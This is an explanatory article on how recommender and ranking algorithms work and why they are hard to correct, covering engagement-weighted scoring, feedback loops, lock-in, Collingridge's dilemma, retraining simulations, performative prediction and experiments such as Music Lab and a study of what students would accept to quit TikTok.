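# Correcting large recommendation and ranking algorithms: feedback loops, lock-in and the limits of monitoring

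## How a feed is ranked, and what correcting it involves

A recommender system is software that chooses which items a person sees on an online service, and in what order. Amazon deployed the first widely known one in the late 1990s to suggest products. Netflix followed with films in 2000, and the big social media platforms adopted the technique in the 2010s. Until then, many of their users got a chronological feed, which showed posts from the accounts they followed, newest first. This worked less well as the volume of posts grew. Instagram has reported that by 2016, before it introduced ranking, its users were missing 70% of the posts in their feeds.

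A ranking system scores the items a user could see and sorts them by score. A recommender does the same but also brings in items the user never asked for, as TikTok's does. Both learn from what people click and watch, which depends on what the software showed them. Knott, Hannah and colleagues (2021) write in *Responsible AI for Social Media Governance* that what such a system learns about a person depends in part on what it learned earlier. Fixing a fault in these systems may not finish the job, as it usually does in an ordinary program, because the fault may already have changed how people behave, and the next version learns from that behaviour.

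### From post to feed

Suppose Ana opens a social media app. A neighbour has just posted a photograph of a puppy, and a local page has posted an angry complaint about the town council. The app processes both posts in a sequence that the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan describes in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms* (2023). He found that the major platforms are much more alike than different in this respect.

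The platform cannot score every post before Ana's feed loads, so a fast, rough filter first picks a few hundred candidates. Both posts get through. A slower model then estimates how likely Ana is to like each candidate, comment on it, reshare it and so on, based on how people with similar histories responded to similar posts. These estimates depend mostly on past behaviour. A post's content matters mainly when the post is new and hardly anyone has reacted to it.

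The system then turns the several probabilities into one number. It multiplies each by a weight, which people at the company choose, and adds up the results:

score(u, i) = Σₐ wₐ · P(a | u, i)

Here u is the user, i is the item, and a is an action such as a like. The weight on that action is wₐ, and P(a | u, i) is the predicted probability that the user will take it on seeing the item. Facebook's 2018 formula had roughly this form, and Narayanan reported in *Twitter Showed Us Its Algorithm* (2023) that the code Twitter (now X) published in March 2023 was also a standard engagement predictor.

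Some invented probabilities for Ana:

| Post | Like | Comment | Reshare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Puppy photograph | 0.20 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Council complaint | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.02 |

With weights of 1 for a like, 10 for a comment and 5 for a reshare, the puppy scores 0.20 + 0.10 + 0.05 = 0.35 and the complaint scores 0.05 + 0.40 + 0.10 = 0.55, so Ana sees the complaint first. If an engineer cuts the comment weight from 10 to 2, the puppy falls to 0.27 and the complaint to 0.23, so Ana sees the puppy first. The order switches at a comment weight of about 3.3. Ana, the posts and the predictions about them are all unchanged. Because the same formula serves everyone, posts that draw comments rather than likes now rank lower in every feed.

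More adjustments come after the score. Castells and Jannach (2023), in *Recommender Systems*, describe working systems as a core ranking followed by further algorithms and business rules. One common adjustment spreads out posts by the same author, so that one friend who posts often doesn't fill the screen. Another is demotion, which lowers an item's rank without removing it, often because a classifier (a model that sorts items into categories, such as "breaks the rules" and "does not") has flagged it. Halving the complaint's original score of 0.55 gives 0.275, which puts it below the puppy without changing the weights.

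It is hard to predict how much demoting a post will shrink its total audience, because people who don't see the post can't share it either. In a simulation for the Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan lowered the chance that a user would see a post. Lowering it by 10% barely changed the post's reach, but lowering it by 20% cut the reach by a factor of ten.

The app then displays the feed and logs what Ana does, and the logs become training data. People pay more attention to whatever is at the top, so engineers have to separate what Ana liked from what she merely saw first. The predictions are not very accurate. As of 2023, users engaged with fewer than 1% of recommended posts on most platforms and a little over 5% on TikTok, so Ana's numbers are higher than is typical. The systems are much better at identifying posts that large numbers of people will like.

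### Why companies rank by engagement

Engagement is recorded behaviour such as clicks, likes, comments, shares and watch time. It is the usual objective of a ranking system, the quantity the company builds the system to increase. A company may want advertising revenue, or contented users who stay for years, but the software can't use either goal to decide which of two posts to put first for Ana at 12:40. It can use engagement, because Ana either reacts to each post on her screen or doesn't. Engagement data is also far more plentiful. YouTube's researchers explained in 2016 that they trained on watches rather than on thumbs-up or surveys because they had orders of magnitude more data on watches.

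Edelson argues in *A New Framework for Understanding Algorithmic Feeds and How to Fix Them* that business models drive the design of feeds and that the safest design is sometimes not the most profitable.

Finishing a video is only a rough sign that someone values it. A person may swipe past a doctor's reminder about flu shots and linger over an angry rant they later regret, and the system logs the rant as a success. Before 2012, YouTube ranked videos by clicks, and misleading thumbnails spread until the company switched to expected watch time. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, a study of Twitter's ranking, found that users did not prefer the political tweets the algorithm picked for them. Ranking tweets by what users said they wanted reduced angry and partisan content, but it may also have reinforced echo chambers.

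### Loops, path dependence and lock-in

In a feedback loop, a system's output shapes the behaviour it next learns from. Many loops are harmless. Ana watches two videos about baking bread, is shown more of them, watches those, and ends up with a lot of bread videos in her feed. Stray, Thorburn and Bengani (2023), in *From “Filter Bubbles”, “Echo Chambers”, and “Rabbit Holes” to “Feedback Loops”*, point out that a loop eventually saturates, because people have limited hours and other sources of information, and because many recommenders force some variety.

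Path dependence means that an outcome depends on early events as well as on the present merits of the options. Another of Narayanan's simulations shows this without a learning algorithm. He simulated the spread of one post twice through the same network, with users resharing at the same fixed rate. By chance alone, the post reached far more people in one run than in the other, and a different part of the network. The effect need not be permanent, since the unlucky post might well take off if the platform showed it to a fresh sample of users a week later.

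Lock-in is harder to get out of than a feedback loop. It is a state that persists after the reasons for entering it have gone, because leaving would mean losing too much. Suppose a cookery teacher joined a platform because it paid well per view. The payments shrink and a rival offers more, but she stays because her 200,000 followers won't all come with her. An engineer can weaken a feedback loop by changing what the system learns from, but no change to the ranking weights will reduce what she would lose by leaving.

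### Four steps of correction

Correcting a ranking system involves noticing a harm (detection), tracing it to the system (attribution), changing the system (repair) and undoing the effects (recovery). Each step needs different evidence and often different people, and completing one does not guarantee the next.

If political posts on a platform grow angrier over a year, anyone can count the angry posts, but the count doesn't show whether the ranking caused the change, since an election or the users themselves might have done so. Knott and colleagues reviewed the studies that outsiders had run up to 2021 and found that some showed significant harm and others none. They attributed these mixed results to the methods, because testing a causal claim requires running different versions of the system on different groups of users and comparing them, which in practice only the company can do. Krauth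 (2022), in *The Dynamics of Recommender Systems*, adds that the stages of a large pipeline are much harder to analyse together than separately, and that creators adapt strategically to whatever the system rewards.

Companies constantly run such comparisons, called A/B tests, but most are short and measure engagement. Facebook found that sending more notifications raised engagement at first but lowered it over a year, a decline that a two-week test would have missed. Even a long test can't detect some harms. If a feed damages public debate, for example, it also affects users in the comparison group, so the two groups look the same.

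A company that knows the cause of a problem may still decline to act on it, or act only partially. In early 2021 Facebook trained a model to identify posts that users rated "bad for the world", and found that posts with wide reach were more likely to fall into that category. The first version of the model suppressed objectionable content but also made people open the app less often, and Facebook deployed a weaker version.

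Recovery depends on people the company does not control. According to research that Narayanan cites, American politicians became less civil online because uncivil posts drew more attention. New ranking weights would remove the reward, but the politicians and the audiences they had gathered this way would keep the habit for a while. The old logs also remain, and a model trained on them reproduces some of the old pattern.

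A platform can depart from this order and attempt a repair before establishing what caused the problem, for instance by switching off the ranking and returning to a chronological feed. This may not work, because a chronological feed also favours accounts that already have a large following.

### Collingridge's dilemma

The gap between knowing about a harm and being able to stop it predates social media. David Collingridge, a British historian of science, called it the dilemma of control in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). "When change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen," he wrote, in a passage quoted in Technology Liberation Front's *The Pacing Problem, the Collingridge Dilemma & Technological Determinism* (2018). By the time a technology's consequences are apparent, he argued, "control has become costly and slow".

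Collingridge's example was the car. Croy's *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology* (1996) recounts his argument that people in 1908 could easily have changed the design and use of cars, but could not have foreseen air pollution or the problem of lead in petrol. Later generations could see the effects plainly but found change very hard. Collingridge attributed this to entrenchment, in which other technologies come to depend on the first, so that changing one means changing many. Genus and Stirling, in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* (2018), discuss this alongside the economist Arthur's related notion of lock-in.

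Collingridge thought prediction hopeless, so he advised people to make decisions they could correct later. In his sense, a decision is corrigible when people can discover a mistake quickly and cheaply, and when the mistake does only minor damage, which they can repair at little expense. He also favoured keeping control costs low (the cost of applying a remedy once a decision proves wrong), keeping several options open, and choosing technologies whose performance suffers little from an error. He admitted that all this is usually expensive.

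A feed's ranking weight is a number that an engineer can change in an afternoon, so at first it seems to do very well on these tests. But a mistake can take years to discover, and by then advertisers, creators and the company's own revenue targets have adjusted to the old number and become much more entrenched than the software.

*Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, objects that the dilemma in its starkest form does not fit the record. New technologies often cause harm in familiar ways. Regulators understood pollutants well enough regardless of which machine emitted them, and they caught up with car pollution even though they started only after millions of dirty cars were on the road. The objection is a good one, but it applies less to feeds than to car exhaust. A feed's effects depend almost entirely on how people respond to it, and the article counts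 risks that depend strongly on people's responses to an innovation among the stubborn cases.

Croy instead criticizes Collingridge's remedy. If being able to correct mistakes costs money, somebody must decide how much to spend on it, and nobody in 1908 could have estimated the cost of a system for monitoring air pollution. Following Collingridge's advice therefore requires some of the foresight he had ruled out. Croy would settle for keeping a few corrigible options among those under development, which seems about right.

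### "Filter bubble", "echo chamber", "rabbit hole"

Unclear terms also make detection harder. Cass Sunstein popularised "echo chamber" for the internet in 2001 and Eli Pariser popularised "filter bubble" in 2011, while "rabbit hole" was already a metaphor for online investigations by the mid-1990s. All three began as loose descriptions, so researchers had to supply their own definitions before they could measure anything.

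Stray and colleagues collected definitions and measurements of the "filter bubble". Pariser used the term to mean a unique universe of information for each person. A later author used it to mean a group whose members choose to talk among themselves, which requires no algorithm. The measurements differ just as much. One team simulated opinions spreading over the follower networks of real platforms and computed how far each person's opinion was from their neighbours'; another measured what share of the news sites people visited over four weeks leaned against their own politics; a third averaged the political slant of the videos that YouTube recommended. These teams could reach opposite conclusions about whether filter bubbles exist without contradicting each other.

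Stray and colleagues propose dropping the terms and testing the feedback loop itself. Anyone claiming that a loop exists would have to measure three things: what users engage with, what the system shows them, and what they think. They would also have to show, using the same measures throughout, that engagement changes what appears in the feed, that the feed changes what people think, and that what people think changes what they engage with. To test whether a video site pushes people towards violent extremism, Stray and colleagues suggest using a classifier to rate how extreme each video is. Researchers would record how often users watch at least two minutes of an extreme video when the site offers it, compute the average extremity of the recommendations, and survey users about their sympathy for political violence. They would then test each causal link in separate experiments.

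In this design, the algorithm determines only the link from engagement to what appears in the feed, so a company can change little by changing its code. Human psychology and the rest of society determine the other two links. The design also shows why many studies prove less than their titles suggest. If a scripted account watches extreme videos and is then shown more of them, that demonstrates the first link but not any effect on people's opinions. It may exaggerate even the first link if the account watches extreme videos more consistently than a person would.

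Stray and colleagues surveyed the evidence in April 2023 and judged that each link probably exists in some form, with effects that are often small and vary with the setting. They knew of no study that had covered the whole loop with real users of a recommender. The only study they cited that covered every part of the loop, by researchers at Google's DeepMind laboratory, did so only in simulation.

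## Simulations of a recommender retrained on its own results

Suppose a site has two videos, and 10% of the people who see either one will click on it. The site puts the first video at the top of the page, where it gets 800 of the next 1,000 views, and the second gets the other 200. The first video collects 80 clicks and the second 20, so software that counts clicks will rate the first four times as good. If the site divides the next 1,000 views in proportion to clicks, the split will on average stay at 80 to 20, although nobody prefers the first video. Researchers have also used song charts to test whether an early lead lasts with real listeners.

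Dividing clicks by views solves the problem here, since 80/800 and 20/200 are both 10%. But if the site stops showing the second video, it will have no views or clicks, and no calculation on the logs can recover its click rate.

Engineers call the general form of this correction inverse propensity weighting. The propensity is the probability that the system shows a given item to a given person, and each click counts as 1 divided by that probability. The first video's 80 clicks become 80/0.8 = 100, and the second video's 20 clicks become 20/0.2 = 100. The method still works when the probabilities differ from person to person, but the weighting makes the estimates noisier. If the second video gets only 10 of the 1,000 views, each click on it counts as 100. There is a 35% chance that it gets no clicks and looks worthless, and a 26% chance that it gets two or more and looks at least twice as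 good as it is. The method also requires the company to have logged the probabilities when it showed the videos.

Random exploration gives views to a video that the recommender has stopped showing. The site sets aside some views, say 100 in every 1,000, and splits them evenly between the videos regardless of their scores. If the second video's true click rate is only 4%, the site loses three clicks by giving it 50 exploratory views. That is a small loss, but a large platform has far more than two videos. Giving 200 views to each of a million new uploads would take 200 million views, and 200 views are only enough to estimate a 10% click rate to within about four percentage points.

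### A hundred simulated users

It is hard to tell on a live platform whether such errors grow over years of retraining, because nobody can rerun the same years without the errors. Researchers have built simulated platforms instead. Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt (2017) describe an early one in *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility*.

The simulated platform has 100 users and adds ten new items at every step. Each user has fixed tastes and would get a fixed amount of value, or utility, from each item. Users can foresee about 98% of that value, so the recommender can still help a little. At each step, every user picks one new item, choosing the one with the highest foreseen value after multiplying by a factor for its place in the list. The factor for place n is n^(−0.8), so a user picks the tenth item over the first only if they foresee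 more than six times as much value in it.

Chaney and colleagues compared six recommenders. One ranked items by popularity, one matched item tags to the user's profile, and one followed the choices of the user's friends. A fourth used matrix factorisation, which describes each user and each item by a short list of numbers inferred from past choices. The other two were baselines. One ordered items at random, and the other was an ideal recommender that ranked items by their true value to the user, which no real company knows.

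The researchers measured how alike two users had become by dividing the number of items both had chosen by the number either had chosen (the Jaccard index). Two users who have each picked ten items, five of them the same, score 5/15, or a third. People with similar tastes should overlap somewhat, so the researchers compared each pair's score with its score under the ideal recommender.

When each recommender was trained only once, users' choices became slightly more alike than the ideal, then drifted back to the ideal level. When the recommenders were retrained at every step, all but the random one pushed users' choices closer together than the ideal, and the excess grew with further rounds without a matching gain in utility. The users who did worst tended to be those whose choices had moved closest to their nearest neighbour's. These users may have unusual tastes that a short list of numbers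 describes badly.

Chaney and colleagues also tried weighting the data to correct for what the recommender had shown. They report that this raised utility and reduced the sameness under repeated retraining, but they call the test preliminary and give no figures.

### Shoppers and listeners

Chaney generated users and items at random. *A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops* (Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues, 2025) started from the real purchase histories of 2,191 Amazon customers and simulated two further years. Each simulated shopper buys as many items on a given day as the real one did. For each purchase, the shopper chooses from the recommender's list of 20 with a fixed probability, called the adoption rate. Otherwise the shopper chooses from a set made up of 40% general bestsellers, 40% personal favourites and 20% unfamiliar items. The researchers tested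 seven recommenders, retrained them every simulated month, and varied the adoption rate from 0 to 1.

The study measured diversity with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when purchases are spread evenly over the items and approaches 1 when nearly all go to a single item. As adoption rose from 0 to 1, the average shopper's coefficient fell by between 11% and 35%, meaning that individual purchases became more even. Across the whole shop, however, purchases became more concentrated under most recommenders, a combination known as the diversity paradox. The extreme case was LightGCN, which learns from the network of who bought what. It ended up recommending only the 20 most popular items, and no item below twentieth place gained any buyers. NeuMF, a neural network and the most accurate of the seven recommenders, left overall concentration roughly unchanged and made shoppers' purchases less alike.

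"Diversity" has a narrow meaning here because the individual coefficient covers only the items a person has bought. Someone who buys coffee and soap ten times each gets a perfect score of 0, as does someone who buys 20 different items once each.

In February 2026, much the same team returned to the question in *The Diversity Paradox Revisited* (Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues, 2026), running eight recommenders on Amazon data and on listening histories from the music service Last.fm. Raising adoption from 0 to 1 had the following effects.

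| | Amazon, 2025 | Amazon, 2026 | Last.fm, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real people behind the data | 2,191 | 1,021 | 366 |
| Evenness of each person's choices | higher | slightly changed | much higher |
| Concentration on popular items | up under most recommenders, by as much as 28% | up under most, by as much as a third | little changed |
| Similarity between users | from 33% lower to 110% higher | more than doubled under three recommenders | at most 15% higher |

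Last.fm listeners had thousands of artists to choose from and their tastes overlapped little to begin with, which probably explains why the recommenders did so little to make them alike. Their listening did become more evenly spread, but under one recommender, SpectralCF, this was mostly across music they already played.

Unlike the earlier paper, the 2026 paper also followed each run month by month. At any fixed adoption rate, individual diversity fell steadily over the two years. Barlacchi and colleagues conclude that the gain reported from end-of-run comparisons is "illusory". That seems too strong, because diversity also fell at an adoption rate of zero, where nobody follows the recommender, so the recommender can't be the only cause. Another likely cause is the rule for unaided choice, which draws four-fifths of the options from bestsellers and old favourites. Isolating the recommender's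 effect requires comparing runs with more and less use of it, and on Last.fm the simulated people who relied on it most still had more even habits at the end.

The two papers also differ over particular recommenders. In the 2025 paper, SpectralCF and another recommender, BPR, made Amazon shoppers moderately more alike. In the 2026 paper, both more than doubled the similarity between shoppers. The 2026 simulation used a different selection of the same purchase histories and trained on a longer stretch of past data. Barlacchi and colleagues had warned in 2025 that the frequency of retraining probably matters and that they had not tested it. Results vary so much within one team's work that a company can't learn from a simulation how much its own recommender concentrates demand.

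### When retraining settles

The simulations leave open whether the model eventually stops changing with retraining, and whether the model it settles on is any good. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) formulates these questions mathematically. It calls a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it predicts. For example, a bank that predicts a customer will default may charge a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely.

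The data used to retrain a recommender depend on the model in use, whereas in ordinary machine learning an engineer looks for the model with the smallest average error on a fixed body of data. A model is performatively stable if it has the smallest average error on the data it produces, so that retraining on those data returns the same model. It is performatively optimal if its error on the data it produces is no larger than any other model's error would be on the data that model would produce. These two definitions can pick out different models.

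Perdomo and colleagues show the difference with a biased coin. Suppose, with numbers invented to fit their formula, that the coin lands heads 60% of the time without any prediction, and that predicting heads with probability 50% + θ raises the true chance to 60% + 0.3θ. An engineer starts with a prediction of 50% and retrains repeatedly. The predictions go to 60%, 63%, 63.9% and 64.2%, then settle at about 64.3%, where prediction and outcome agree. Yet a model that predicts 75% has a smaller average squared error. The coin then lands heads only 67.5% of the time, so the prediction is wrong, but the chance of heads is further from 50%, which makes the outcome easier to predict. A recommender that did the same would make people more predictable, so even the performatively optimal model may be bad for users.

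Retraining can also fail to settle on a stable model. Suppose everyone avoids a road when it is forecast to be busy and takes it when it is forecast to be clear. Each forecast is then wrong, and retraining on the result makes the forecast alternate between busy and clear forever.

The main theorem gives a condition under which this can't happen. It uses three quantities. The sensitivity ε says how far the data move when the model's settings change by one unit. The smoothness β limits how abruptly the slope of the error can change, and the convexity γ measures how sharply the error curves upward around its minimum. Retraining converges to a single stable model if

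ε < γ/β

because each round then multiplies the distance from that model by at most εβ/γ. If that factor is 0.5, ten rounds reduce the distance about a thousandfold. Perdomo and colleagues also prove that when the model's influence on the data is weak, the stable and optimal models lie close together. If the condition fails, retraining may still converge, but the theorem no longer guarantees it.

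A feed's influence on clicks is not weak, so this guarantee may not cover it. *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (Hardt, 2026) gives a more hopeful result for strong influence. Hardt assumes that part of each outcome, such as the effect of a video's quality, does not depend on the model, and calls this part the stable signal. If engineers rescale the scores after each retraining, so that only their relative sizes carry over, the ranking converges to the order given by the stable signal, however weak that signal is. If clicks are 90% due to placement and 10% due to quality, the gap on Hardt's measure shrinks by at least a tenth each round, so after 22 rounds it is at most a tenth of its starting size. A penalty on large predictions can have a similar effect.

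This appears to contradict Chaney's simulation, in which more retraining made matters worse, but those recommenders learned from users' raw choices without correcting for what the list had shown them. Hardt assumes that every item keeps some chance of appearing, so his theorem doesn't cover the video with no views. His main results also assume unlimited data. The stable signal may also be something other than quality. If a misleading thumbnail attracts clicks wherever the site places it, retraining will converge on misleading thumbnails.

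Exploration and correction help a system estimate what users want, but they don't stop exposure from changing it. Khritankov and Pilkevich (2021), in *Existence Conditions for Hidden Feedback Loops in Online Recommender Systems*, simulated a single user whose interest in an item rises a little with each click and falls a little each time the user ignores it. The user's interests kept growing more extreme even when the recommender explored at random 10% of the time. Neither fully random recommendations nor random noise in the user's interests stopped this growth, though the random recommendations slowed it. An occasional loss of interest, as when a person tires of a subject, did limit the loop. How often real people lose interest this way matters most, and the researchers had no data on it.

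### Language models and belief

A loop of this kind could also affect people's beliefs. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea to chatbots built on large language models, which learn from people's opinions and then influence them. It defines lock-in as a belief becoming irreversibly entrenched, which is stricter than defining it as a state that is merely hard to leave.

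Their mechanism is double counting. For example, 100 people and one chatbot might all be trying to estimate the same quantity. Each person collects evidence and tells the chatbot their current estimate, and the chatbot combines the estimates and reports back. People treat its answer as independent evidence, although it includes their own earlier estimates, so they become more confident than they should be. They then pass that confidence back to the chatbot, which returns it to everyone.

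Let N be the number of participants including the chatbot, λ₁ the weight the chatbot gives each person's estimate, and λ₂ the weight each person gives the chatbot's. If (N − 1)λ₁λ₂ is greater than 1, the chatbot and the people reinforce each other's confidence faster than new evidence arrives, and the group settles on a wrong value. With 100 people, the condition is met if both weights are just above 0.1. Qiu and colleagues note that people tend to trust a crowd less as it grows, so a large group doesn't necessarily meet the condition. The theorem doesn't give the size of the error, which could be as small as the third decimal place.

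They then used a small language model, GPT-4.1-Nano, to simulate 100 people and an authority they consulted. The four topics came from a Reddit debating forum and included whether population decline is good for future generations. On every topic, opinions started out divided but were bunched near one end of the scale after 200 rounds. However, the researchers had told the simulated people how far to trust the authority and gave them no new facts during the simulation. Copies of one model may also agree more readily than people do.

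For evidence from real users, Qiu and colleagues analysed a year of conversations between about 167,000 people and older versions of ChatGPT on a site that gave access to it. They measured the variety of concepts in what users wrote, especially about morality, politics and religion. On those subjects, variety fell over time among users of GPT-4 and rose among users of GPT-3.5. A more specific prediction, that the trend would bend downward when the site switched to a newer version of a model, held at all three switches on the main measure. In a further test that followed the most active 1% of users individually, all six measures pointed towards less variety, but only two of the results were statistically significant.

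The researchers say they don't know why the drops occurred and call the evidence preliminary. They also say that a language model's influence on people need not be harmful or irreversible. What people type into a chatbot only roughly indicates what they believe, since they may start using a new version for different tasks.

### What the simulated users can't do

Barlacchi and colleagues note that their simulated shoppers lack price sensitivity, brand loyalty and a taste for novelty. The last omission matters most here, because a bored shopper might break the loop. The shoppers also can't leave, because the number of purchases each day comes from real records. Chaney's users must likewise choose something at every step. In these simulations, creators don't change what they make to suit the ranking, and users don't hear about items from rival sites. Some of these omissions exaggerate the loop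 and others understate it, so the net error could be in either direction.

Barlacchi and colleagues cite a controlled experiment by Lee and Hosanagar on a real shopping site, which also found that recommendations made individuals' purchases more diverse but total sales less diverse. The experiment supports the direction of the effect in the retail results, but not its size or its course over two years of retraining.

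None of these simulations switches the recommender off partway through to see whether users recover. Barlacchi's team fixed the adoption rate for each run. Qiu's team never removed the authority, so it did not test the irreversibility in its definition of lock-in. Chaney's single-training run comes closest, and the excess similarity faded in it, but only the retraining stopped and the recommender stayed on. It could recommend only items that existed when it was trained, and users never chose the same item twice, so the similarity may have faded simply because users had used up its best suggestions.

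The missing test would be easy to run. A researcher could simulate a year at an adoption rate of 0.8, set the rate to zero, and compare the second year with that of identical shoppers who had never had a recommender. The result would still depend on the rule for unaided choice. If that rule draws on old favourites, the shoppers will keep buying what the recommender led them to buy, because the rule builds that habit into the simulation. Measuring how long such habits last requires real users, which is why researchers have switched the algorithm on and off for people on X.

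## Two experiments on lock-in: song charts and the price of leaving TikTok

A record company can't release a song into the same market twice to see whether it would be a hit both times. *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (Salganik, Dodds and Watts, 2006) describes an experiment that came close to this with real listeners. Its website, Music Lab, offered 48 songs by unknown bands and ran several copies of its download chart side by side.

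The 14,341 participants came mostly from a website for teenagers. They could play a song, rate it from one to five stars, and then download it. One group saw only the names of the bands and songs. The researchers used a song's share of this group's downloads to measure its quality, meaning how much people liked it when they chose on their own. They randomly assigned everyone else to eight "worlds", where participants also saw how many earlier visitors to their world had downloaded each song. The counts in every world started at zero.

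They ran the experiment twice. The first time, the songs appeared in a grid, in a different random order for each visitor. The second time, visitors who could see the download counts got a single column with the most downloaded song at the top, which is closer to a ranked feed.

In both experiments, popular songs took a larger share of the downloads in all eight worlds than in the group without counts, as measured by the Gini coefficient. The ranked column increased this concentration further.

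To measure unpredictability, Salganik and colleagues compared each song's share of downloads in every pair of worlds and averaged the differences. A song with 2% of the downloads in one world and 6% in another adds a difference of four percentage points. Some differences would arise by chance even if nobody influenced anybody, so the researchers also randomly split the group that saw no download counts in two, 1,000 times, and compared the parts. The worlds differed more than these parts did, and showing the songs in a ranked column increased the differences between worlds.

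The best songs never did very badly and the worst never did extremely well, but the others could finish almost anywhere. In the *New York Times Magazine* in 2007, Watts gave the example of "Lockdown", by a band called 52metro, which ranked 26th of 48 for quality but came first in one world and 40th in another.

Salganik and colleagues expect social influence to be stronger in real markets, which have advertising, critics and friends who talk to each other. But everyone in a Music Lab world saw the same counts, whereas personalised feeds differ between people. Fletcher, Ormosi and Savani (2023), in *Recommender Systems and Supplier Competition on Platforms*, cite an experiment on Spotify in which recommendations made each person's podcast listening less varied but listening across all users more varied. They still warn that the pull towards popular products makes it harder for new suppliers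 to enter a market.

Krumme, Cebrian and colleagues (2012) reanalysed the Music Lab data in *Quantifying Social Influence in an Online Cultural Market*, separating the decision to try a song from the decision to download it. They concluded that the download counts affected which songs people tried, but made no material difference to whether people downloaded a song once they had heard it. This should make correction easier, because listeners could still judge songs for themselves after a site stopped steering them towards the wrong ones.

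### Turning the chart upside down

In *Leading the Herd Astray*, Salganik and Watts (2008) tested whether listeners would correct a false chart. In a second music market, with 12,207 participants, they inverted the songs' true popularity, so that the least downloaded song appeared to be the most downloaded, and so on through the list.

For most songs, the false popularity became real over time. But the very best songs eventually recovered, so the chart as a whole did not stay inverted. People also downloaded fewer songs in total when the chart was false.

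A ranking fault on a platform could leave a similar pattern, because the old click counts remain after the fault is fixed. Outstanding items may recover without help. If a fairly good item never regains its place, the loss is smaller but much harder to notice, because nobody knows how well the item would otherwise have done.

### Why an early lead lasts

The Pólya urn, a simple game with coloured balls, produces the same kind of divergence without differences in quality. The urn starts with one red and one blue ball. A player draws a ball at random, returns it with another of the same colour, and repeats. Each draw is like a listener copying a randomly chosen earlier download.

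The first draw is equally likely to be red or blue. If it is red, the urn holds two red balls and one blue, so the next draw is red with probability 2/3. After two draws, the urn holds one, two or three red balls out of four, each with probability 1/3. In general, after n draws, every number of red balls from 1 to n + 1 is equally likely. A long run is therefore as likely to end with 10% to 20% red as with 50% to 60%.

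Yet the red share settles down in each run. If the urn holds 800 red balls and 200 blue, the next draw changes the red share by less than a tenth of a percentage point, and it would take 600 blue draws in a row to bring it back to half.

The economist W. Brian Arthur applied similar reasoning to rival technologies in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989). A technology has increasing returns if it becomes more valuable to each user as more people adopt it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that half of all buyers value technology A at 10 and technology B at 8, and the other half value A at 8 and B at 10. Each earlier buyer of a technology adds 0.1 to its value. Buyers arrive in random order, and at first they all choose their favourite. If A gets more than 20 buyers ahead, its lead adds more than 2 to its value, so even people who would otherwise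 prefer B choose A, and everyone does from then on. In this model, one technology is certain to win eventually, and Arthur showed that with increasing returns it may be the one that serves people worse in the long run.

Arthur's buyers are locked in because anyone who chooses B alone gives up the benefit of A's larger following. Music Lab's listeners lost nothing by ignoring the chart, so they were not locked in. The experiment shows path dependence in what people notice, which is easier to undo than lock-in.

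### When people correct a false lead

The sociologist Arnout van de Rijt argued in *Self-Correcting Dynamics in Social Influence Processes* (2019) that mismatches between popularity and quality usually correct themselves. A small change to the urn shows how this could happen. Suppose a fraction s of listeners copy a random earlier choice, and the rest judge for themselves and pick red with probability q. If the current red share is x, the chance that the next choice is red is

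s·x + (1 − s)·q

If x is higher than q, this chance is lower than x, so the red share tends to fall. It drifts towards q as long as some people judge for themselves. Hardt's theorem about retraining is encouraging for a similar reason.

However, the correction can be extremely slow. On average, the gap between x and q shrinks in proportion to n^(−(1−s)), where n is the total number of choices so far. To halve the gap, the total has to grow fourfold if half the listeners copy others, and about a thousandfold if nine in ten do. Correction may fail if the leader attracts more than its proportional share of attention, as the top item in a list often does. For example, a song with 60% of past downloads might get 70% of the next ones.

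People may also correct some errors more readily than others. *A Cultural Evolution Approach to Digital Media* describes an experiment by Muchnik and colleagues on more than 100,000 comments posted to a site similar to Reddit. The researchers gave some new comments a false up-vote, gave others a false down-vote, and left the rest alone. The false up-votes attracted more up-votes. Comments with a false down-vote received more votes of both kinds, and their final scores were no worse than those of the untouched comments.

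So users undid the unfair penalty but added to the unfair advantage. If feeds work the same way, a fault that wrongly promotes posts will have longer-lasting effects than one that wrongly demotes them, as long as users still see the demoted posts.

### What students would accept to quit

A student who quits Instagram may lose touch with friends who stay, unlike a listener who skips a popular song. Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2024) estimated the cost of this in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, which the *American Economic Review* published in December 2025. In the summer of 2023, they asked American college students how much they would want to be paid to deactivate TikTok or Instagram for four weeks.

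The students had a reason to answer honestly. Each one accepted or refused a series of offers until the researchers had narrowed down the student's price for quitting. A student who would quit for $60 but not for $40, for example, counts as having a price of $50. A computer then set the actual offer. If it was higher than the student's price and the student was among those selected, the student would quit and receive that amount. Overstating the price could not increase the payment, and might mean missing an offer the student would have accepted.

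The researchers then asked students to imagine a mass deactivation at their university. They first asked how much money each student would want to quit if all the other participants were also offered money to quit. Then they let each student choose whether all participants, including the student, would deactivate their accounts or keep them. Students who wanted everyone to quit were asked whether they would still choose this if they could be paid to leave things as they were. Here, "willing to pay" means willing to give up that payment.

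| Answers from people who used the platform | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Average payment wanted to quit alone | $55 | $47 |
| Average payment wanted to quit if other participants were also asked to | $39 | $37 |
| Average amount they would pay for everyone to quit | $24 | $6 |
| Share willing to pay for everyone to quit | 60% | 46% |

Someone can want $55 to quit an app alone and also pay to have everyone quit it, because the two amounts measure different things. Let X be the share of other people who use the app, u(1, X) the value of using it, and u(0, X) the value of staying off it, with the value of a world without the app set to zero. The payment someone wants for quitting alone measures u(1, X) − u(0, X), while the answer about everyone quitting measures only u(1, X).

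For TikTok, the average difference is $55 and the average u(1, X) is −$24, so the average u(0, X) is −$79. Taken literally, the average student is $24 worse off using TikTok than if nobody on campus used it, but would be $79 worse off as the only person without it, and so keeps using it. Bursztyn and colleagues call this a product market trap. People are in such a trap if the product's existence makes them worse off but quitting alone would make them even worse off.

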